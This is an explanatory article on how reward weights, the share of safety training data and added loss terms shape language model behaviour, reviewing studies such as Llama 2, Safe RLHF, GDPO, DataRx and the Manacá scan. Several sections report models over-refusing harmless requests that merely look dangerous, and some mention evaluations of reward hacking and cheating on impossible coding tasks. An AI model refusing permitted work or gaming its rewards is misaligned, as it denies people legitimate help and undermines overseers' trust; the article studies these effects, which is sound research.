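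Both accounts offer a plausible cause in a production system, which no small experiment can do. The goblin case is stronger evidence because OpenAI compared the reward on matched responses and tracked the habit during training, whereas it calls its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment. Neither case shows how much a model changes when a weight goes up by a given amount, because OpenAI published no weights and several things changed at once. For example, the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which would have encouraged some mentions of goblins without any reward.

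### Sums, switches and constraints

The effect of a weight also depends on how the developer combines the signals. A weighted sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. A detailed but dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a total of 0.66. A refusal that scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.44, so training favours the dangerous answer.

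Meta avoided this exchange when it trained the chat versions of Llama 2 in 2023. It had one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and another for safety, $R_s$, and used a rule to choose between them:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the dangerous answer gets a reward of 0.1, its safety score, on any prompt. The refusal gets 1 on prompts Meta had tagged as safety prompts and 0.2 on others, so its reward is higher either way. On untagged prompts, helpfulness can't compensate for a safety score below 0.15. Above that threshold, safety has no effect, so a response with a safety score of 0.16 gets the same reward as an equally helpful one with a score of 1.

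The threshold of 0.15 acts as a weight. Meta chose it using a set of safety tests, where 89 per cent of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, but these made up only 55 per cent of all the unsafe responses. A higher threshold would have flagged more unsafe responses but also penalised more safe ones. Meta then standardised the combined score and subtracted a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

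Another approach is to set a limit on harm and let the training program find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and maximised the average reward on condition that the average cost stayed below a limit. The policy is trained on

$$\frac{R(x,y)-\mu\,C(x,y)}{1+\mu}$$

where the multiplier μ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At μ = 1, reward and cost have equal weights. At μ = 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Dai and colleagues also tried several fixed weights. Very high and very low ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones did less well than the adjustable multiplier.

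The developer still has to choose the limit, just as a developer using a KL controller has to choose the target divergence. Because the limit applies to the average, a batch can meet it even with a few very harmful responses if the rest are safe enough.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

To measure the effect of a weight, a researcher has to train the same model several times, changing only the weight. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) did this in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* to obtain baselines for a new method. They trained each of four models five times with GRPO, setting the weight on helpfulness to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and giving the rest to harmlessness. Reward models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers.

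They repeated the experiment with school mathematics problems that came with two extra instructions, such as using at most 40 words or no commas. Here the two rewards were for a correct answer and for following the instructions. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average score among the five versions:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Correct answers | Instructions followed |
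|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 1.06 | 29 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.20 | 16 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 29 points | 20 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 39 points | 24 points |

The first two columns are in reward-model points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.57 to 0.86 means a rater would prefer the more helpful response 64 to 70 per cent of the time. That is a modest effect for moving from no weight on helpfulness to full weight. The effect on mathematics is much larger, probably because the goals conflict more directly. A model limited to 40 words has little room to work through the problem.

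The scores mostly moved in the intended direction. For each task, every model has two scores and four pairs of neighbouring weights to compare, which gives 32 comparisons across all models. Raising a goal's weight lowered its score in four of the 32 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in two for mathematics.

The differences may have stayed small because Karouzos and Aletras trained only small adapters (sets of added parameters) for 500 updates and set the penalty coefficient β to 0.2, which is high for rewards that GRPO has standardised. They trained each of the five versions once, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. The experiment also had no separate test of over-refusal, so a higher harmlessness score could come from better judgement or from more refusals.

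The paper's own method, LambdaMix, produces a wider range of scores from a single training run. It trains one adapter for each goal, and the same weight determines how strongly each adapter acts and how much each reward counts. Users can change the weight without retraining. Between the two extremes of the weight, Qwen3.5-9B's helpfulness score varied by 1.93 points and its harmlessness score by 1.98. Across the four models, the ranges were 1.1 to 4.7 times as wide as those of the separately trained versions.

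In one control experiment, Karouzos and Aletras varied the reward weights during a run while keeping the mixture of adapters fixed. The resulting model barely responded to a change of weight, with ranges of 0.14 and 0.17. This doesn't show that reward weights have no effect, because the adapters always acted in the same proportions, so a single policy was trained towards many different balances in turn and could not distinguish between them.

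In one example, the LambdaMix version of Qwen3.5-9B was asked about manipulative marketing techniques. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical strategies instead (harmlessness score 10.6). With equal weights, it explained how false scarcity works and called it deceptive (5.8). With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained price anchoring and added an ethical caveat (7.8). The last score rose even though harmlessness had less weight, so a generally orderly trade-off can reverse on an individual prompt.

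### Raising a weight can lower the score it rewards

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. An automatic tool scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- syntax, the share of the notation's rules that it follows;
- readability, based on measures of size and complexity;
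- fidelity, its similarity to a reference diagram.

These runs used either equal weights or weights of 3:1:1 favouring each quality in turn. All of them began with supervised fine-tuning and then used an algorithm similar to GRPO. In the table, "Valid" is the number of usable diagrams out of 105, and the scores are averages over those diagrams only.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B: syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid | Qwen 2.5 14B: syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid |
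|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Equal, separate code | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| Syntax × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Readability × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Fidelity × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

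Llama did worse on every quality that received extra weight. Tripling the weight on syntax lowered its syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, and the model began to produce similar, poor diagrams regardless of the description. For Qwen, extra weight worked as intended only on readability, raising that score by 0.023 but lowering its syntax score. Extra weight on fidelity made Qwen's diagrams more readable but less faithful.

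Rombach and colleagues suggest that the trainer gets too little information when one quality dominates the reward. It compares only four diagrams at a time, and if those four hardly differ in syntax, a reward based mostly on syntax ranks them almost at random. The researchers also note that readability is the easiest quality to improve, since a model can always draw a simpler diagram. This would explain why Qwen's readability rose under all three unequal weightings.

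The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears for the team's conclusion that equal weights are the safest default. The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, implemented in separate code, yet their Llama syntax scores differ by 0.057. In runs without supervised fine-tuning, the same two rewards gave Llama syntax scores of 0.664 and 0.839. Chance or a detail of the code can therefore account for a difference of 0.175, two thirds of the drop the team attributes to the 3:1:1 weighting.

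The lower of those two runs also casts doubt on the explanation. Its weights were equal, yet it ended with 0.664 for syntax and 0.885 for readability, almost exactly where the syntax-heavy run ended. Llama can evidently reach these scores without unequal weights. When the team skipped fine-tuning, all three unequal weightings gave better syntax than this equal-weight run, which reverses the ranking in the table.

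The reported significance tests compare two finished models on the same descriptions, so they can show that these two models differ, but not that another pair trained with the same reward weights would. Showing that would have required training each setting several times. The results are good evidence that a higher weight doesn't guarantee a higher score, but weak evidence that 3:1:1 weights cause collapse.

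The reward for an unusable diagram may matter as much as the weights. It was −1 in all the runs above. When Rombach and colleagues raised it to 0, Llama hardly changed, but Qwen used one simple template for every description. Its syntax score fell to 0.750, with almost no variation between descriptions, while readability rose to 0.964. This is also a comparison of single runs.

### Goals that don't compete

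At the other extreme, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, found that weights made almost no difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images such as charts and geometry diagrams. Its reward was

$$\alpha R_{\text{answer}}+\beta' R_{\text{step format}}+\gamma\,(R_{\text{answer format}}+R_{\text{steps}})$$

where the terms cover the correctness and the format of the final answer and of the intermediate steps. (The prime distinguishes this weight from the KL coefficient.) They tried several combinations in which each weight was 1 or 2. On five benchmarks, no score moved by more than 0.6 points, and they conclude that their method is insensitive to the weights.

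The range of weights was narrow, and no term came close to dominating or disappearing. If every term has the same maximum, the reward for a correct answer made up 20 to 40 per cent of the largest possible total. The terms also rarely conflict, because correct steps usually lead to a correct answer and a response can have the right format whatever it contains. Choi and colleagues saw similarly small effects in their tool-use experiment, where the rewards tended to rise together.

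Removing a signal had a larger effect than reweighting it. Without the reward for correct steps, scores fell by 1.1 points on average and by 2.3 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. But the paper lists identical scores for plain GRPO without the procedure for finding the most important steps, so this comparison may have removed more than one reward.

When goals do compete, a change in the weights alters the preferred response only if it moves them past the point where another response scores higher. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which introduces a way to train directly on preference pairs for several goals, gives examples from models trained with harmlessness weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Both models refused to write a sexually explicit scene. Both also gave the same basic advice about repairing a relationship, which was to apologise, listen and change, though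 one was more cautious and the other sounded more like a friendly coach. A developer who checked only these prompts would see a difference in tone, but the two models might respond completely differently to a borderline request.

A developer who trains a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has no separate weights to adjust, so the balance between the two depends on the data and on what the reward model learns from them. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both.

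The models trained with all the weight on harmlessness preferred the refusal 98.7 per cent of the time on requests that deserve one. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, they preferred the helpful answer only 5.8 per cent of the time. A policy trained against such a model would learn to refuse both kinds of request.

Mixing the data didn't combine the strengths of the specialised models. Of the test cases that at least one specialised model judged correctly, the mixed models got 57 per cent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. Part of this shortfall comes from the measure itself, because two models that err in opposite directions are almost never both wrong, so the measure counts nearly every case. The mixed models also gave scores closer to zero even when they chose correctly. A policy trained against a mixed model therefore receives a weaker signal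 unless the developer rescales the rewards or lowers β.

These reward models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, are far smaller than those leading developers use. A larger model may have more capacity to represent both goals.

### Standardising can cancel a weight

Because GRPO standardises the total reward, it can hide differences between the signals that make up the total. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, their standardised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both, the scores are the same, so that response gets no extra credit for passing the second check.

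The same calculation can erase the weights. Suppose three responses to a prompt have the following scores, and the developer tries two sets of weights:

| Response | Correct | Brief | Total at 0.9 and 0.1 | Total at 0.51 and 0.49 | Standardised total, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 | −1.15 |

In this group, GRPO pushes towards correctness as strongly with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 as it would with 0.9 and 0.1, although a developer who chose the first pair probably wanted the two goals to count about equally. The weights also have no effect when only one reward varies. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, brevity alone determines the standardised scores, whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1.

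The GDPO method standardises each reward separately, applies the weights and then rescales the whole batch. Before that last step, responses A and B would score 0.46 with the first set of weights and 0.01 with the second, so the developer's choice of weights still affects the scores. In a tool-use task, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO chose tools correctly 32.8 per cent of the time and used the right format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO.

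GDPO's advantage over GRPO isn't consistent. Karouzos and Aletras trained models with both methods at the same five weights and measured the area under each trade-off curve. GDPO had the larger area in five of ten combinations of model and task, and GRPO in the other five. Within LambdaMix, separate standardisation helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, two of four on mathematics, and neither of the two tested on rewriting comments to protect privacy.

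Standardising rewards may give too much influence to those that barely vary, because it divides them by a small standard deviation. A goal that the model almost always meets can therefore strongly influence the few groups where a response still misses it.

### Easy rewards

Changing a weight can also have little effect when one goal is much easier than the other. The NVIDIA team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

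A likely reason is that an answer over the limit loses the length reward. Going over therefore raises the expected reward only if the extra reasoning increases the chance of being correct by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.5, that chance has to rise by more than 50 percentage points, for example from 20 to over 70 per cent, and few problems allow so large a gain. At 0.25, it has to rise by more than 25 points, which is possible on more problems.

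The team then changed the rule so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer now earned nothing, whereas before, with equal weights, it had earned as much as a long correct one. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
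| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The set has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gains of 3.1 and 4.6 points are about one problem each. The change in length is far too large to be noise. With the new rule and equal weights, a long answer earns a higher expected reward than a short one if it more than doubles the chance of being correct. That is realistic on a problem the model rarely solves in a short answer. When the weight on length is lowered to 0.25, the chance only has to rise by more than a quarter. As expected, the share of over-long answers under the new rule rose steadily as the team lowered the weight.

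## How much does the share of safety data change the model?

Developers also balance goals through the mix of training data, and OpenAI published a direct test of this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same compute. They trained one only on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of that mixture with conversations meant to teach beneficial traits.

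A language model wrote these conversations based on 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields from medicine to law. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 without the added data to 0.607 with it.

The model with 5 per cent trait data also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations unrelated to the new dataset, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the mean gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

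The model was also less affected than the baseline by a prompt telling it to play a careless medical adviser. Its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

The experiment tested only two settings, 0 and 5 per cent, so it can't show whether 1 per cent would have been enough or 20 per cent better. The paper describes the other 95 per cent of the data only as standard. That data may well include some safety training, in which case the baseline's true safety share is above zero. In a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues give the share of safety data only as "a small fraction".

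### What the 5 per cent had to contain

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations, again as 5 per cent of prompts, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait rewards improved on seven. Because the share of prompts was the same, the difference came from the reward.

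The subject of the conversations mattered less. In another run, the 5 per cent was all health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

The added data also increased refusals. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained with the trait data refused 23.9 per cent of requests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

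The team tested whether refusals explained the gains by comparing the two models only on questions that both had answered. The model with the trait data still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average. But seven of the 20 measure the trained traits, and the average gain on those was 20 points. The average gain on the other 13 was 6 points, and it was close to zero on the tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning. Any improvement on those two tests when refusals are included probably came from the additional refusals.

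Chance could explain part of the difference too. The error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. The model with the trait data also gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test where training in fairness and caution wouldn't obviously help. Still, all three models with trait rewards beat the baseline on tests outside their training, and the model with the helpfulness reward did not, though it would also have looked good if the baseline run had merely been unlucky.

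### Earlier experiments with small shares

Meta tried more settings when it developed Llama 2 in 2023. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in every run and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data therefore made up between zero and about 10 per cent of the whole mixture, and the smallest addition made up only about 0.1 per cent.

As Meta added safety data, its safety reward model scored responses to risky prompts higher, and very bad responses became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed level. The trained model refused more harmless requests, but even with all the safety data it refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts. It refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous much more often.

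Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned first-generation LLaMA models on general instructions plus a few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the total. This made the models substantially safer and hardly changed their scores on standard benchmarks. With more safety examples, the models began to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

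Both experiments raised the share by adding safety examples to a fixed set of other data. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) also changed the total number of examples along with the share. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages on 60,000 general examples, on 5,457 safety examples, or on a mixture of 35,457 examples, 15 per cent of them safety examples. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the mixture cut harmful responses by 55 per cent relative to the starting model and won 71 per cent of comparisons with that model on general prompts. But the general-only dataset was eleven times as large as the safety-only one, so comparing the three datasets can't isolate the effect of the share.

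### Diluting a fixed set of safety examples

The share can also fall while the number of safety examples stays the same. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, combined 4,000 safe responses to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals) with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples, so the safety share ranged from 50 down to 17 per cent. As the number of general examples increased, the models kept more of their abilities but gained less in safety.

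Their main comparison puts numbers on this trade-off. It includes models trained on the safety examples alone and on a mixture with 12,000 general examples. The team also trained adapters, instead of all parameters, on the safety examples alone:

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
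| All parameters, 25% safety data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Adapters, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All parameters, 25% safety data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Adapters, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

When the team trained all parameters, adding 12,000 general examples to the same 4,000 safety examples undid most of Llama's improvement on these jailbreaks, but it also restored Llama's knowledge score. For Qwen, the general examples restored only 1 of the nearly 11 points lost in mathematics.

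With adapters, a safety share of 100 per cent did little harm to either model's abilities, though Mistral 7B lost somewhat more than the other model, including about 3 points on the knowledge test. The best share therefore depends on how training changes the model. A developer who uses adapters may not need general data to protect mathematics or knowledge. The comparison did not test whether such a model refuses too much.

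Mou and colleagues also compared sources of general data and found that LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of ability. They attribute this to the choice of data, but the difference in safety share could explain it on its own. They used all 1,030 LIMA examples and 10,000 from each of the other two sources, so safety data made up about 80 per cent of the mix with LIMA and 29 per cent with each of the others.

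### The Manacá scan

In October 2026, a Brazilian team reported a finer scan in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which describes the safety training of a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The team first tried DPO, which failed. In one attempt, the model learned to rank a refusal above a harmful answer for almost every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts when writing its own responses. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked much better, so the team then studied what to mix with the refusals.

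The team took up the question after changing the mixture by accident. It had increased the number of harmful prompts used to generate refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the number of general examples the same, so general data fell from about 49 per cent of the mixture to 10.6 per cent. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50 per cent of harmless test prompts.

In the scan, the team kept 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of help with legitimate requests fixed, and varied the general data from 10 to 60 per cent of the mixture. The recommended 40 per cent is therefore the share of general data, not safety data. The table also gives the share of refusals, calculated from these numbers. The over-refusal count at 30 per cent is calculated from the team's combined score.

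| General data | Refusals in the mixture | Harmful prompts handled safely (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

With 40 per cent safety data, the safety rate was 93.8 per cent and the over-refusal rate was 8.8 per cent. The drop in over-refusal from 11 prompts to 3 is probably real, but the choice between 40, 50 and 60 per cent depends on one or two prompts. Menezes and colleagues ranked the settings by the harmonic mean (an average that penalises imbalance) of safety and the share of harmless prompts answered, which is 92.5 at 40 per cent and 90.7 at 50 per cent. By the same formula, 60 per cent scores 90.9, so the score does not fall steadily above 40 per cent. They ran each setting once and call for tests with 150 to 300 prompts of each kind before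 the turning point is treated as established.

The model's behaviour also depends on which examples the training data contains, as two versions built before the scan show. They had almost the same proportion of general data, 48.7 and 48.3 per cent. The second had 280 examples of help with legitimate requests instead of 145, with extra weight on cases such as a user asking how to support a friend in crisis. The second version refused 4 of the 34 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for the first, and was no less safe on the harmful ones. On larger tests, the second version handled 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful prompts safely and refused 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones.

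### When safety data makes a model less safe

The contents of the safety data can even reverse its effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and medical questions. This kind of training can weaken a model's refusals even if the data are harmless. To counteract that, the team added one safety example for every hundred task examples, drawn at random from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models carried out, averaged over the seven tasks:

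| Model | No safety data | 1% from Aegis | 1% from BeaverTails | 1% selected from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

For the mathematics task GSM8K, 1 per cent is about 72 examples. Adding 72 from Aegis cut Llama's rate from 31 to 5 per cent, but adding 72 from BeaverTails raised it to 68 per cent. The team attributes the increase to noisy examples. BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe answers, for training classifiers, and if the random draw included unsafe ones, the added data partly taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

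The last column shows the team's own method, which picks examples where the model's current response is furthest from the safe one. It picks only from refusals of harmful requests, so some of its advantage over random sampling may come from that filter alone.

A simpler experiment supports the idea that useful examples correct existing mistakes. The team split harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. It then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal as the training response, so only the prompts differed. Training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely made all three models safer than training on those it already refused.

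The team also varied the share of safety data for models trained on GSM8K. With BeaverTails, more safety data made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small amount made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of harmful responses again. The team suggests that a narrow set of examples teaches the model a few local patterns instead of a general boundary. When safety improved, over-refusal usually rose too.

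### Adding harmless look-alikes

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) offer the clearest test of how to limit over-refusal. They sampled 64 responses from a Llama model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that succeeded only some of the time. They then trained the model on its own safe responses to half of these prompts, either the hardest half or a random half. In further runs, they alternated the same examples with an equal number of helpful answers to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, for instance by setting up a role-play.

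| Llama 3 8B, training data | Successful jailbreaks | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Across two models and two sets of test prompts, the look-alikes cut refusals of similar harmless prompts by 41 to 62 per cent in runs with a random half and by 23 to 42 per cent in runs with the hardest half. The rate of successful jailbreaks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points but stayed below its starting level.

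Adding the look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, also halved the share of safety examples from 100 to 50 per cent and doubled the length of training. Gupta and colleagues argue that look-alikes teach a distinction that ordinary harmless prompts can't. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model on jailbreaks mixed with ordinary harmless prompts, so part of the improvement could be due to the smaller share of safety examples.

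The comparison between the two halves does hold the share constant, because both mixed runs used the same number of jailbreaks and the same look-alikes in the same positions. Choosing the hardest jailbreaks lowered the success rate from 7.9 to 5.1 per cent but raised refusals of look-alikes from 30 to 49 per cent. So even at a fixed share, choosing different examples can by itself move a model a long way along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The same contrast appeared in a 3-billion-parameter model.

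### How much is chance?

Two training runs with identical data and settings can differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on general instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one model carried out 73 per cent of the requests and another trained the same way carried out 82 per cent. Part of this spread came from randomness in the responses, since a single model's score also changed when the team repeated the test.

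The range of five draws from a bell curve averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points for one run and 5.5 points for the difference between two runs. Typical variation is probably smaller, since this was the widest case, and it should also be smaller for models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing.

By this standard, the 52-point gap between the two datasets in *DataRx* is far too large to be chance, and so is the 49-point drop in refusals when Gupta and colleagues added look-alikes to the random half. The 2.8-point gap in successful jailbreaks between their hardest and random halves could be noise in a single pair of runs, although a similar gap in the second model makes that less likely. OpenAI's 9.1-point gain is an average over 53 evaluations, so it should vary less than any single score, but averaging doesn't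 remove errors shared by all the evaluations of one run.

Small tests add uncertainty. A perfect score on 16 prompts, as in part of the Manacá scan, is compatible with a true rate of about 81 per cent. Menezes and colleagues also found errors in their automatic scoring. Their detector counted 6 of the final model's 218 responses as failures to refuse, but they read these 6 and found that 4 were refusals in unexpected wording and 1 was a real failure. In a separate test, the language model judge declined to score two of the six safety questions for any model, so the average covered only four.

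Fraser and colleagues' grader agreed well with human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81). Grader errors matter most when one training method changes the style of refusals, because the errors then differ between the models being compared.

### Where the turning point lies

In these experiments, the first safety examples usually bring most of the safety gain, and over-refusal rises as the developer adds more. This would make sense if the model can already refuse and only has to learn when to do so. A few hundred examples are enough for that, and once the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in training, there are few mistakes left for similar examples to correct.

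If every suspicious-looking prompt in the data leads to a refusal, refusing anything that looks suspicious fits the data as well as the rule the developer wants. Adding harmless look-alikes that the model should answer discourages this over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' mixed data, half of the jailbreak-like prompts were harmless and meant to be answered, so a model that went by appearance alone could not tell the two kinds apart. The 8-billion-parameter model partly distinguished them, carrying out 5 to 8 per cent of the jailbreaks and refusing 30 to 51 per cent of the harmless look-alikes.

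The base model affects where the turning point comes. After the same procedure, the 3-billion-parameter model still refused 52 to 72 per cent of the look-alikes, perhaps because it was less able to tell the two kinds apart. In *DataRx*, Mistral started out much less safe than the other models. With 1 per cent of good safety data, it still complied with 38 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 7.5 per cent for Llama.

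A recommended share of safety data applies to only one stage of training. Manacá's safety training was a short final stage after fine-tuning on 291,223 other examples. Refusals made up 51 per cent of the recommended mixture for that stage, but the 1,539 refusals were only about 0.5 per cent of the examples across both stages. The 51 per cent figure therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that 3 per cent was enough for LLaMA. Examples seen last may affect the model more than those seen early, so neither 51 nor 0.5 per cent converts directly into a share for a single-stage recipe.

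The recent studies that tested several shares of safety data used models of at most about 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. OpenAI's experiment is closer to current practice, but it tested only two shares, which is too few to locate a turning point. Refusals in everyday chats had already nearly doubled at 5 per cent, and a run at 10 per cent would have shown whether the benefits were still growing faster than those refusals.

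## How much do added loss terms change the model?

Changing the data mixture isn't the only way to protect a goal that training would otherwise neglect. Developers can also add a term to the objective, with its own coefficient, λ. Four such terms are common:

| Added term | Used in | Failure it should prevent | Risk if λ is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction on pretraining text | RLHF | Loss of skills that the reward ignores | The model goes back to imitating web text |
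| Likelihood of the preferred response | DPO | Falling probability of good responses | Training becomes plain imitation |
| Entropy bonus | Reinforcement learning | Loss of variety | Incoherent text |
| Length penalty | Reinforcement learning | Padding | Answers too short to be correct |

Lambert counts the first two among devices that are mostly "scaffolding", which developers add to stabilise one set-up and drop in the next generation of models.

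### InstructGPT: pretraining text or a stronger KL penalty

To repair InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mixed the pretraining text of GPT-3, its starting model, into PPO. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

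| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 27.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the added loss term recovered all of the performance lost in PPO training on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without worked examples, the term helped much less on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model without the term scored 13.1, and the PPO model with it scored 15.2.

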